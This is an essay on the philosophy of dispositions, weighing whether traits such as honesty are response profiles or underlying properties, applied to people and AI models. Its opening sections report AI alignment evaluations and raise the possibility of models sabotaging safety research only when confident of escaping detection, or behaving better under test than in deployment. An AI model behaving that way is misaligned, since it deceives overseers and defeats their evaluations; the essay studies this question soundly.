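# Dispositions as powers or as stimulus-response profiles: which account fits stable traits

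## Dispositions, traits and the question between the two accounts

A disposition, such as fragility or honesty, is a property characterised by what its bearer would do under certain conditions. A trait is a lasting disposition that usually shows itself in many kinds of response to many kinds of situation. People ascribe traits to one another and now also to AI models, calling one cautious and another sycophantic. Philosophers offer two broad accounts of what a trait is: a pattern of responses across situations, or an underlying property that produces the pattern.

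The choice between the two accounts matters most for situations we have no evidence about. If a model has declined to deceive in every test so far, for example, the choice affects what we can say about how it would act in a situation unlike the tests.

Testers already face this question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They cast four models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, gave each of them chances to sabotage safety research by doing the work badly, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. They cautioned that a model with a propensity to sabotage might act on it only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for some other trigger. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* similarly cautions that GPT-5 may behave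 better in Apollo's tests than in other environments or in deployment. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, give some reason to take such caveats seriously. They found failures in new simulated scenarios after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the older ones.

### From a glass to an honest person

The fragility of a drinking glass is a disposition. A blow is the stimulus, the condition that triggers the disposition, and breaking is the manifestation, the response in which the disposition shows itself. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, takes as the general criterion that a disposition is a persisting state that makes its manifestation possible, whether or not the manifestation ever occurs.

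The glass also has a shape and a thickness. Philosophers call these categorical properties, meaning properties not defined by what the object that has them would do. They agree that roundness is one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) says it is unclear what the agreed examples have in common.

When struck, a fragile glass breaks because of its molecular structure, which is the causal basis of its fragility. In 1982, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson gave a widely used definition of a causal basis as the property, or complex of properties, that together with the stimulus is causally sufficient for the manifestation. If the disposition manifests only with some probability, the basis and the stimulus are together sufficient for the manifestation to have that probability. This matters here because people and AI models do not always respond to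 the same stimulus in the same way.

For an honest bookkeeper, the stimulus is an occasion on which she would gain from a false statement, and the manifestation is that she tells the truth anyway. She remains honest when there is nobody to deceive, just as the glass remains fragile on its shelf. The anatomy of her brain would usually count among her categorical properties. The causal basis of her honesty is whatever in her combines with the temptation to bring about the true statement, perhaps a concern for the truth, a habit, or the neural organisation underlying either. The analogy with the glass is weaker here, because one can examine the structure of a glass and explain why it breaks, but nobody can yet identify the corresponding basis in the bookkeeper. Whether there is a single basis to identify is an open question.

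To attribute a disposition to an AI model, one must first identify what has the disposition. It might be the trained weights (the numbers learned in training), the deployed system (the weights plus instructions, tools and filters), or the character that the system plays in conversation. For example, a filter that blocked every false statement would make the deployed system truthful without changing the weights.

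Researchers who evaluate AI also distinguish capabilities from propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The question about deception concerns a propensity. A model that cannot compose a plausible lie will pass every deception test, but passing is not evidence that it is honest.

### One track or many

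In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle warned against treating the brittleness of glass as the model for all dispositions. Some dispositions are single-track, meaning that they pair one kind of stimulus with one kind of manifestation. Ryle's human example is the pipe-smoker, whose habit shows itself in filling, lighting and drawing on a pipe, and in little else. Pride is multi-track, because it shows itself in many different ways. To convey Elizabeth Bennet's particular pride in *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show what she did, said, thought and felt in a great many situations. Elizabeth turns Darcy's slight at a ball into a funny story, turns down two offers of marriage that would have made her secure, and refuses to make a promise that Lady Catherine has no right to ask for. These episodes share no single type of action, so nobody could define her pride as the tendency to do one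 particular thing whenever a certain sort of occasion arises.

Daniel Dennett gives a more everyday example in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. A bank balance expresses the bank's disposition to honour a customer's commitments up to a certain sum, charge for the account at a certain rate, release cash from its machines on command, and so on through "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". Dennett considers how the bank keeps track of all this a question for technicians.

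Philosophers disagree about which dispositions are multi-track. Fragility, Ryle's example of a simple disposition, looks multi-track because twisting or shaking a glass may break it, as well as striking it. E. J. Lowe denied that any disposition is multi-track, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most metaphysicians accept that some are. On either view, a thousand variations on one test question for honesty cover only one track.

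Any account of traits must also explain what makes different behaviors manifestations of one trait, as when Elizabeth's pride comes out as wit on one evening and as refusal on another. Perhaps the behaviors only resemble each other in a way that interests us, or perhaps they have a common source.

### Meaning, truth and prediction

Much of the confusion about traits comes from treating three questions as one. What does it mean to call someone honest? If the statement is true, what facts make it true? What does it justify us in predicting?

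The simplest proposal about what it means to have a disposition is that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in that way were the stimulus to occur. Rudolf Carnap tried to replace this "would" with the plain "if" of formal logic, on which a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. But then "if it is put into water, it dissolves" is true of every iron bar that never gets wet. Carnap's remedy was a rule that determines whether a thing is soluble only once it is in water, which leaves open whether a dry sugar lump is soluble. Later philosophers turned to counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what would happen. These face problems with masks, which block a manifestation, and finks, which change the disposition just as the stimulus arrives.

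Two people can agree that "fragile" means roughly "would break if struck" and still disagree about whether we need to explain what it is about the glass that makes this conditional true. David Armstrong thought that categorical properties and the laws of nature make it true, and that "fragile" is a convenient way of talking about them.

Predicting behaviour is also separate from knowing what a trait is. A lender can forecast repayments quite well from past accounts without a theory of what thrift is. Conversely, someone might know exactly which structure makes a glass fragile without knowing how that structure behaves at minus eighty degrees. Knowing what makes a trait ascription true helps predict behaviour in a new situation only if one also knows how that truth-maker operates there.

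### The two accounts

On the **profile view**, a trait is a profile or a summary of one. A profile pairs every possible situation, including those that never arise, with the probability that the bearer responds in a given way. For deception, the profile is the function *p*, where *p*(*s*) is the probability that the bearer deceives in situation *s*. Calling a model honest means only that *p* is low across the situations that matter, so two systems with the same profile have the same trait whatever goes on inside them. Dispositionalism about belief and desire is a related view in the philosophy of mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the claim that to believe or desire something is to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Some versions count dispositions to have further thoughts or conscious experiences as well as dispositions to act, so a profile can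 include more than outward behaviour.

On the **basis view**, to have a trait is to have an underlying property that produces the profile. The trait causes and explains the responses, and they are evidence for it. The bookkeeper tells the truth on Monday and again on Thursday because of something about her that was present on both days. Calling her honest is a claim about that underlying property, even if the speaker can say very little about what it is. The claim is false if her truthful statements have no common source, which would not make it false on the profile view.

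The claim that traits are powers grounded in categorical bases is only one form of the basis view, though people often state the view that way. A power is a real property of a thing that explains its dispositional behaviour, and theorists of powers disagree about whether a power needs a categorical basis. Fragility plausibly rests on the arrangement of molecules. But an electron has no known parts whose arrangement could ground its charge, and some philosophers conclude that charge is a bare disposition, one with no causal basis distinct from itself. The 1982 definition of a causal basis leaves open whether the basis of a disposition could be a further disposition. For example, the basis of the bookkeeper's honesty might be a standing motive, which is itself a disposition. An argument that honesty has no categorical basis would therefore refute only the version of the basis view that requires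 one.

### A record is less than a profile

A record is a finite list of what a bearer did in the situations it actually met. A glass that nobody has ever struck has an empty record, but there are still facts about how it would respond to a blow of any given force. Neither account identifies a trait with a record, and some familiar objections to the profile view are really objections to that cruder idea. Suppose a second bookkeeper has been just as truthful as the first, but only because she fears the auditors. The two women have the same record but different profiles, because the second would lie in a year when no audit was possible. A profile theorist can therefore say that the second is not honest without mentioning her motives.

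Souly and colleagues attach a caveat of the same form to their result. One model might have a low probability of sabotage in every situation, while another might have a low probability when it thinks it might get caught and a high one otherwise. If the second model thinks it might get caught in every test, the two could produce identical records.

Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules makes the gap look even wider. Let "quus" be a function that agrees with addition for all the numbers a person has ever added and gives the answer 5 for anything larger. Every sum the person has worked out fits both functions. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the puzzle to language models and concludes that dispositions, or probability distributions, give no reason to believe that they extend in the right way beyond the domain on which they were formed.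 It is true that a record of behaviour fits many profiles. It is a separate claim that a model may have a definite disposition outside its training domain that is not the one its makers wanted. Neither claim rules out other evidence, such as evidence about how the model learned or how it computes its answers, but someone would have to produce it.

Test reports often give a single rate, which is less informative than the record it summarises. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. They object that such a rate depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. Suppose a model deceives in 1% of ordinary situations and in 50% of those where deception is advantageous. Its overall rate would be 5.9% if ordinary situations made up 90% of the test set and 25.5% if they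 made up half, even though the model's profile is the same in both cases.

### What "stable" can mean

A trait is supposed to be stable, and the word covers several things.

"Stable" can mean *the same over time*. The bookkeeper's profile this year is what it was ten years ago. For the weights of an AI model, this kind of stability is almost automatic, since weights that nobody alters assign the same probabilities to the same input in March as in June. The deployed system isn't guaranteed to be stable in this way, because its developer can rewrite the instructions or replace a filter overnight.

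A trait can be stable over time or across situations. A man who is scrupulous with his clients but cheats at cards every Friday for thirty years has a profile that is constant over time, though his honesty varies a great deal between settings. Calling the profile stable doesn't settle whether he is honest, honest at work, or neither, unless we specify which kind of stability we mean.

"Stable" can also mean *the same under changes to the bearer*. Heat treatment can toughen a glass, illness or sudden wealth can alter a person, and developers alter a model whenever they train it further. A profile describes a bearer only as it currently is, so a model might have a low probability of deceiving in every possible situation and still lose that profile after a short course of training on something unrelated. To count such a model's honesty as shallow, a profile theorist has to add a second profile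 that describes how the first responds to interference. A basis theorist would ask how firmly the underlying property is fixed.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that outputs which evaluators approve of are not enough to establish that a model is aligned, and asks for evidence that its value-sensitive dispositions stay stable under perturbation, distribution shift and changing incentives. Most of this demand concerns stability across situations, since distribution shift is a change in the mix of situations and incentives are features of situations. Further training could also change these dispositions. One of the four models in the sabotage study was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly and colleagues found that the snapshot and the released model performed very similarly on some measures of how well each could recognise a test. This is evidence that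 one ability survived whatever changed between the two versions, but it does not show that the disposition not to sabotage safety research survived too.

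## The profile view: a trait is a pattern of responses across situations

Ryle made the classic case for the profile view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he also warned against treating brittleness as the model for every disposition. His main target was the idea that a word like "vain" names inner events that cause a person's behaviour and that nobody else can inspect. He agreed that calling a man vain goes beyond anything we have seen him do, but added, in a passage William Alston quotes in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971), that "this going beyond is not a going behind". On his view, we are saying what the man would do on other occasions, and we can say this without assuming a hidden cause.

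Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, explains that for Ryle, "he boasted from vanity" brings the boast under a law-like statement that whenever the man sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. It does not report a pang of vanity followed by a boast. Ryle called such statements inference tickets, because they entitle us to move from some facts about the man to others, such as how he will behave at the next party. Elizabeth Anscombe objected that a man can boast from vanity once without being vain. This is a good objection to Ryle's account of the single boast, but it does not affect his account of the trait.

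The view is attractive partly because it posits nothing hidden, so a dispute over whether someone is vain cannot become a dispute about something neither side could ever observe. It also makes clear what evidence counts. Ryle imagines a man who gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, perhaps from patriotism, perhaps to escape military service. The man's own explanation may not be frank, so we look at the rest of his conduct to see whether he is timid and hates regimentation, or cares little for money and would sacrifice anything to help win the war. People do ascribe traits in roughly this way, without needing evidence about the brain.

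Ryle also drew a stronger conclusion, that a trait is not a state of the person, and Alston argues that this does not follow. A concept may describe only what a thing would do, while the state it applies to, like the molecular structure of a fragile glass, has other features. So even if Ryle is right about what "vain" means, he has not shown that vanity is only a pattern of responses.

### From a record of conduct to a rate

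Versions of the view differ in how much they include in the pattern. Stuart Hampshire included the least, arguing in *Dispositions* (1953) that to call someone generous is to sum up how he has behaved so far, on the whole. On this account generosity differs from fragility, because a person who has never done anything generous cannot be generous. Alvarez defends a close variant, on which a person is generous only if generosity has moved them on enough occasions. She means this as a claim about what generosity is, as well as about how we detect it.

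Thirty years later the psychologists David Buss and Kenneth Craik turned the idea into a method of measurement, the act frequency approach. They asked people to think of the most dominant individuals they knew and list things they had done that showed dominance, such as taking charge after an accident. Other people then rated how good an example of dominance each act was. A person's dominance over a given period is how often he performs such acts compared with other people. Buss and Craik accepted that a trait of this kind explains nothing, because calling a man dominant only reports a trend in his conduct that still needs explaining.

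Vollmer (1993), in *A theory of traits*, criticises the approach for not explaining behaviour and for assuming that all traits are dispositions to behave. Vollmer holds that some traits are purely behavioural, some purely mental and some both. A profile theorist can accept this by counting thoughts and feelings as responses. The complaint about explanation is harder to answer. Ryle would say that we learn something when we learn that a boast was typical of the man, and not a joke or a dare. That is true, but it explains one boast by pointing to others like it, and we still do not know why he keeps boasting. Much of the disagreement between the profile view and the basis view is about whether an account of traits must explain that.

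Another fault of counting acts is that the count depends on how many chances a person gets. A castaway who has grown up alone on an island might be ready to give half her food to the first sailor who lands, but on Hampshire's account she is not generous before anyone arrives.

### Alston's T-concepts

Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, deals with this by relating responses to situations. Each of his "T-concepts" pairs a category of situations with a category of responses. Cooperativeness pairs reasonable requests with compliance, and persistence pairs difficulties with carrying on. A person's cooperativeness depends on how often she complies across a representative set of reasonable requests, and on how fully she complies when she does. Alston calls such a trait an "S-R frequency disposition", where S stands for the situation.

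Alston's test for a T-concept is whether it would be contradictory to say that someone has the characteristic but rarely shows it in behavior. It is contradictory to say that someone is very cooperative but rarely complies with reasonable requests. But a man can have a strong need for close relationships and never seek them, since he may be too afraid of rejection, and a crack shot may hardly ever pick up a pistol. Needs and abilities are therefore not T-concepts. Alston thinks the most interesting concepts outside the T-group get their meaning from a theory of how desires, beliefs and abilities together lead to action. The profile theorist can therefore use T-concepts to account for sociability and cooperativeness, but much of what we say about people's characters falls outside that account.

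Alston adds that to ascribe a T-concept is also to claim that something more or less stable in the person is responsible for the regularity, without saying what it is. This is a step towards the basis view. The added claim is clearly useful when all we have is a record of behaviour, because a man might comply with every request for a year by coincidence, and we would not want to call him cooperative for that. It is less clear that a full profile needs the claim, since the coincidences would not extend to all the requests he could have received but didn't.

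Ideally, Alston says, we would find out whether someone has a trait of this kind by observing them in several large sets of the relevant situations, working out how often the response occurs in each set, and checking whether the frequency stays about the same. He grants that we can seldom do this in practice, and there is no sharp line between a frequency that is stable enough and one that is not. Despite both difficulties, he still sees whether someone has a trait as an ordinary empirical question.

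### What an average hides

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability that a person responds aggressively in situation *s*. A test usually reduces this profile to a single score, which is a weighted average:

score = *w*(*s*₁)*p*(*s*₁) + *w*(*s*₂)*p*(*s*₂) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)*p*(*s*ₙ)

Each weight is one kind of situation's share of the test, so the weights add up to 1. The following example has two people, A and B, and three kinds of situation.

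| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone teases them | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Someone warns them | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Someone praises them | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, a tester would report that A and B are equally aggressive. A coworker would also want to know that it is safe to warn A but unwise to tease him, and that the reverse is true of B. When teasing makes up 60% of the test, A looks much more aggressive than B. If warnings made up 60% instead, with 20% each for teasing and praise, A would score 0.28 and B would score 0.52.

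We can see exactly what is going on by subtracting B's score from A's. Praise drops out, because both respond to it in the same way, and what remains is

0.6 × (*w*(teasing) − *w*(warning)).

So A scores as more aggressive whenever the test contains more teasing than warning, and B does whenever it contains more warning, even though neither has changed. The mix of situations in a test can reverse the ranking of two people, just as the mix in a benchmark can raise or lower a model's deception rate.

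By Alston's standard, 0.4 does not measure a general trait of aggressiveness in either person. A T-concept implies roughly the same frequency of response in every large set of normal situations, and A's frequency runs from 0.1 to 0.8 depending on the kind of situation. Alston makes allowances for passing moods and for abnormal situations, such as those with severe penalties, but teasing is normal. He also allows the manner of response to vary. A may use his fists one day and sarcasm the next and still count as equally aggressive on both days, just as a highly creative person need not be equally creative in music and science.

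Alston remedies this by narrowing the category of situations. We can say that A is aggressive towards people who tease him and B towards people who warn him. But it is hard to know where to stop, because A may take teasing well from his brother and badly from a stranger. Alston concedes that the situations may have to become so specific that the concept is no longer useful for describing a personality.

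The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed keeping the narrow statements and treating the whole set as what distinguishes a person. On their view, A has a characteristic if-then profile: if someone teases him, he usually lashes out, and if someone warns him, he usually doesn't. This view avoids the trouble with averages because it doesn't average his behavior across situations.

Mischel and Shoda, though, explained if-then profiles by an underlying system of expectations, goals and feelings, different parts of which become active in different situations, so they should not be counted as holding the profile view. Alston had noticed a similar move in Mischel's earlier work. If the only problem with traits were that they are too broad, the obvious solution would be to use narrower ones, such as aggressiveness towards one's parents. Mischel had instead replaced traits with expectancies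 and values, which are concepts of another type. People can accept the if-then profile as a description of A and still disagree about whether anything of that type underlies it.

### Adding thoughts and feelings

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes the most in the profile. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) uses the example of being hot-tempered, which we associate with a cluster of dispositions: to respond angrily to minor provocations, to cool off slowly after a fight, to feel frustration quickly as well as to express it, and so on. He calls this cluster a stereotype and thinks that having the trait is just matching the stereotype well enough, with the standard depending on the context.

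A stereotype includes dispositions to have experiences and to move from one state of mind to another, as well as dispositions to behave. Suppose one man stays calm when people cross him and another seethes but never lets it show. If we count only outward behaviour, their profiles may be the same. On Schwitzgebel's account they differ, because the second man is disposed to feel angry.

The dispositions hold only if all else is equal. A hot-tempered man who keeps quiet because someone is pointing a gun at him is still hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel calls such deviations excused. They typically stay within a narrow range of circumstances and give us no reason to expect the rest of the pattern to fail. He doubts that any rule could separate all the excused deviations from the others, and thinks we have to rely on practised judgement, as scientists do when they decide whether an exception threatens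 a generalisation. If he is right, we cannot ascribe traits simply by checking a person's responses against the profile.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes a manager called Alfred, whose career owes much to favours from an older colleague, Bertie. Alfred would react gratefully if Bertie appeared looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful to Bertie, and thinks that once we have described how Alfred is disposed to act and feel, there is nothing more to report. If we posit something deeper, we are left wondering what Alfred's attitude really is. According to Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, cases in between having a belief and lacking it are the primary argument for Schwitzgebel's account of belief.

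Such cases favour the profile view only if there is nothing to find beyond the pattern of responses. Suppose we discovered that Alfred has one standing attitude to Bertie, a resentment that pity sometimes hides. We would then have reason to say that he is not grateful, which would not have been obvious from the full list of his reactions.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel offers the separate argument that Ryle's case needed. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who are disposed to act, think and feel in the same ways although their inner workings are quite different. If we said that only Trina "believes" things, we would soon want a word for what she and Jordan have in common, and we would end up using it instead of "believes" because it would be more useful for most purposes. He takes the same view of personality traits. Extraverts'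 brains produce their patterns of response, but the patterns are what make them extraverts, so anyone with exactly the same patterns would be exactly as extraverted.

In the 2012 paper he applies this even to imaginary visitors from another planet who reliably trade, plan and feel as if they value molybdenum over gold, but who turn out to be made of undifferentiated balsa wood. He would say that they do value molybdenum over gold. Alston's rider counts against saying so, since nothing in the balsa wood seems capable of being responsible for the regularity.

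The argument about Trina and Jordan depends on what we care about when we ascribe beliefs and traits. Schwitzgebel says we care how people would act and feel, and not about their inner workings, except insofar as those support the pattern. But that exception may be large. In the story we already know that Trina and Jordan share all their dispositions, whereas in life we see a small part of someone's profile and have to guess the rest, which gives us a practical reason to care about whatever supports it.

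### A belief-like concept for language models

In a 2023 blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel applied his approach to AI. Language models may have no experiences, in which case they lack part of the human profile for belief, so he defined a thinner concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. According to his later article, a model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often mentions it where relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know it, and commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions should also be fairly stable absent new evidence.

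A single correct answer is therefore not enough for belief*. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Its answers varied, and one reply named iron before concluding that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the model had no belief* on the matter, although models of that time answered consistently enough about Paris to qualify. Those models are now old, but the same standard applies to newer ones. We could define a trait such as caution* in the same way, by removing the feelings from the human stereotype of caution. To tell whether a model had caution*, we would need to know how it is disposed to respond, but not how it is built.

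### What unites the pairs in a profile

A profile is a set of situation-response pairs, and any such pairs can form a set. So unless defenders of the profile view appeal to a common source, they have to explain what makes responses as different as Elizabeth Bennet's part of one trait.

Profile theorists reply that the concept of a trait determines which responses belong to it. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes show how this could work even for a trait nobody has thought about before. Most of us could say at once that a nerdish love of squid involves pictures of squid in conspicuous places and passionate feelings about how squid compare with octopuses, and we could say this without knowing anything about what causes those responses.

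This explains how varied responses can belong to one trait, but not why they should occur in the same person. Suppose someone coins a word for people who are punctual, afraid of geese and good at whistling. The word picks out a set of dispositions as definitely as "proud" does, but learning that a man is punctual and afraid of geese gives us no reason to think he whistles well. Schwitzgebel relies on our ordinary concepts to group dispositions that do tend to occur together. In his 2000 paper, he says that people who fit one part of a stereotype are generally apt to fit other parts, and that stereotypes for belief would have little purpose otherwise. This is a claim about people, so it can't be made true by how we define a concept.

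Timothy Schroeder and Peter Carruthers have similarly complained that accounts like Schwitzgebel's neglect what we could learn from science about why the dispositions occur together. Schwitzgebel replied in 2012 that there were not yet better scientific categories for the things we care about. He also suspected that scientists studying what underlies our everyday concepts would generally find several structures that do not match those concepts, rather than a single unified one.

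His more interesting reply is that people shape themselves to fit stereotypes. A man who thinks of himself as easy-going may laugh at a joke at his own expense because that is what easy-going people do. His responses would then be consistent without any special mechanism for being easy-going. But his picture of himself would explain that consistency, and a basis theorist could fairly claim the picture as part of the trait's basis.

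### Vetter on stimuli

Barbara Vetter raises a different objection to profiles. She argues that many dispositions have too many and too varied stimuli to be defined by them. A vase may break because someone drops it, twists it or pours boiling water into it. A single description that covers all of these is likely to be empty, such as "whatever would break it". Listing them separately gives an endless series of if-then statements and doesn't explain what makes them a single disposition. Vetter concludes that we should define a disposition by its manifestation alone. A fragile thing is one that can break easily, and an irascible person is one who can easily become angry.

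Some traits seem to fit this proposal. Alston himself notes that one can be methodical or energetic in almost any situation that involves doing something. Other traits fit it badly. Carrying on with a task counts as persistence only if the task has become difficult. Defining persistence as the disposition to carry on in spite of difficulties only moves the stimulus into the description of the manifestation. Manifestations can also be as varied as stimuli. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether splintering, breaking cleanly in two, or the collapse of a house of cards counts as a manifestation of fragility.

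Vetter's proposal has the same problem with averages. To say how easily someone becomes aggressive, we have to take a weighted average over many possible situations. If we give teasing, warning and praise equal weight, A and B become aggressive equally easily. That may be all a word like "aggressive" conveys, in which case Vetter has described the word correctly. But the average doesn't tell us how A responds to teasing, which we would need to know before deciding whether to tease A.

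Her argument does count against defining a trait by listing its stimuli, but the profile view does not need such a list. A profile assigns a probability to every situation, whether or not anyone can write the situations down, and the trait concept only has to indicate which responses matter and over what range. Having infinitely many stimulus-response pairs need not be a problem in itself. For an electron's charge, one short equation gives the force between it and another charge at any distance. Nobody has such an equation for A, so we may know how he responds to teasing, warnings and praise without knowing how he would respond to an apology.

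## The basis view: a trait is an underlying property that produces the responses

On the basis view, a person acts honestly in different situations because of some lasting property, and her honesty either is that property or depends on it. The same property would lead a bookkeeper to report the accounts correctly, hand back the extra change a shop assistant gives her, and admit to a friend that she forgot his birthday. Defenders of the view compare this to an electron, which carries the same charge wherever it is, so one equation covers its response to other charges at every distance.

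The main argument for the view is that responses which go together need an explanation. Suppose half the population shows each of ten kinds of honest conduct. If the ten were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would show all of them. If one person in five did, we would want to know why. The reason might lie outside these people, such as a strict employer they all worked for. If we could rule out outside causes, we could reasonably conclude that something about the people themselves was responsible. It needn't be a single thing, since the ten habits might support one another. How closely people's responses do go together is a question for psychology.

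An underlying property would also explain why a trait lasts when nothing triggers it. Both accounts can say that the castaway was generous before the sailor landed, since a profile includes what she would have done. On the basis view, she would have shared her food at any point in her years alone because whatever would have moved her to share was there all along. Ellis and Lierse (1994), in *Dispositional essentialism*, call this the Continuing Existence argument. They object only to a stronger conclusion that people draw from it, that the lasting property must be categorical. This follows only if no other kind of property can last without support, and they see no reason to believe that.

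Things with different histories can also share a trait. A new glass and a forty-year-old glass are equally fragile if they have the same structure. David Lewis held that any two things exactly alike in themselves, and subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. There seem to be exceptions. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a key loses its disposition to open his front door when someone changes the lock, though the key itself does not change. Some human traits may be like this. A man might stop being intimidating because he moved to a town where most men are larger. Honesty looks more like fragility, since moving to another town does not by itself make anyone less honest.

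The basis view also better explains some cases in which the behaviour has the wrong source. Fileva, in *Two Senses of “Why”*, imagines a man who keeps trying to win admiration and envy, but only because a neuroscientist is secretly manipulating his brain. Fileva thinks this man is not vain, and that Ryle's account wrongly implies that he is. A profile theorist could answer that the man would lose interest in admiration if the neuroscientist stopped, so he doesn't have a vain man's profile. But this answer treats the neuroscientist as part of the man's situation rather than part of the man. The obvious reason is that the cause of the behaviour lies outside him, and a profile theorist isn't supposed to need facts about causes to say who is vain.

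### Four accounts of the underlying property

Basis theorists disagree about what the underlying property is and how a trait relates to it. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the truth because of a certain neural organisation, N. The four main accounts would then imply the following.

| Account | What her honesty is | Could someone without N have the same trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | N itself, given the actual laws of nature | No |
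| Prior, Pargetter and Jackson | The property of having some basis or other that makes her tell the truth | Yes |
| Mumford | Her honesty is her particular instance of N | Yes, and that person's honesty would be an instance of something else |
| Molnar, Ellis and Bird | Something that may rest, in the end, on powers with no categorical basis | The account leaves this open |

Armstrong reasoned that a disposition is, by definition, whatever property plays a certain causal role. For fragility, the role is to make the object break when something strikes it. Scientists discover that a particular molecular structure plays this role in glass, so the fragility of glass is that structure. The identity is contingent, because a different structure might have played the role under other laws of nature. Armstrong also had a more general reason for identifying dispositions with categorical properties.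 He objected to properties that involve a relation to something that doesn't exist, and the fragility of an unbroken glass seems to point towards a breaking that may never happen.

For Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some other property that causes certain responses. Owning a vehicle is a rough analogy, since one person can do it by owning a van and another by owning a bicycle. This brings their account close to the profile view. On both, Schwitzgebel's Trina and Jordan, who share all their dispositions but have different inner workings, would have the trait. The accounts differ over his visitors made of balsa wood, who on the second-order account would value molybdenum over gold only if something in the wood was producing their behaviour.

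### Three theses about dispositions

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson make the case for the second-order account in *Three theses about dispositions* (1982). They argue that every disposition has a causal basis, that a disposition is distinct from its basis, and that dispositions do not cause anything. Few people who explain conduct by character would welcome the third thesis, but it is hard to avoid if one accepts the first two.

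Their argument that every disposition has a causal basis starts with an object in a deterministic world, where earlier conditions and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Someone knocks the object. If earlier conditions settled that it would not break, it is not fragile. If they settled that it would break, something sufficient to produce the breaking was already in place. So a fragile object must have a causal basis. This last step needs more support, because the sufficient condition might lie partly outside the object. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument also leaves open whether the basis is anything other than the fragility itself.

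In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the related claim that a physical object with a disposition necessarily has some intrinsic characteristic in virtue of which it has the disposition. J. L. Mackie objected that two objects could be alike in all their intrinsic properties and still have different dispositions. We can apply the basis view to people without settling that question, because it is enough that something about a person is usually responsible when she has told the truth for thirty years.

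Prior, Pargetter and Jackson give two arguments that a disposition is distinct from its basis. One relies on Saul Kripke's work on names. If each of two names refers to the same thing in every possible situation as it does in the actual one, and both actually refer to one thing, then they could not have referred to different things. "Brittleness" and the name of a microstructure seem to be names of this kind. But a different microstructure could have been the basis of brittleness, so brittleness is not the microstructure.

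The other argument is from multiple realisation, which means that one disposition can have different bases in different things. *The Identity Theory* gives the example of elasticity, which a rubber band has because of its polymer chains and a metal rod has because of its atomic lattice.

1. If a disposition is identical with its basis, elasticity is the property of having polymer chains.
2. For the same reason, elasticity is the property of having an atomic lattice.
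3. So having polymer chains and having an atomic lattice are the same property.

The conclusion is false, so at least one of the first two statements must be false. Defenders of Armstrong can reply, as John Heil does in similar cases, that a single loose word covers several similar properties. The elasticity of rubber and the elasticity of metal would then be different properties, each with just one basis. This reply is harder to accept for traits, because it implies that two honest people would not share a trait if their neural organisations differed, and that an honest person and an honest AI model almost certainly would not share one.

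Mumford accepts that elasticity in general is not any one structure, but he holds that a particular rubber band's elasticity is its polymer chains and a particular rod's elasticity is its lattice. Philosophers call this a token identity theory because it equates particular instances of properties, not general types. Prior objected that it is hard to see how an object's instance of one property could be its instance of another when the two properties are different.

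*The Identity Theory* raises the further problem that a disposition may have no unique instance of a basis even in one object. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the truth both out of respect for her clients and because she believes God requires it, and either motive would be enough on its own. If her honesty is one of these motives, it seems arbitrary which. If it is the two together, losing her faith would end that instance of honesty, although she would go on telling the truth as before. The second-order account avoids this problem, since she has some basis or other throughout.

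That advantage comes with a drawback. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that the basis of fragility, together with the blow, is sufficient to produce the breaking, so no other property of the glass helps produce it. If fragility is distinct from its basis, then neither does fragility. Suppose the bookkeeper tells a client about an expensive mistake she made, and a colleague explains that she confessed because she is honest. If N was sufficient to produce the confession, and her honesty is distinct from N, then her honesty did not produce it.

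This would not trouble Armstrong or Mumford, who deny that her honesty is distinct from what produced her behavior. Others have challenged the assumption that one event cannot have two sufficient causes. Jonathan Schaffer thinks such events are common. When a large rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough to break it. But the halves are separate parts, each with its own share of the impact, and honesty and N are not related in that way.

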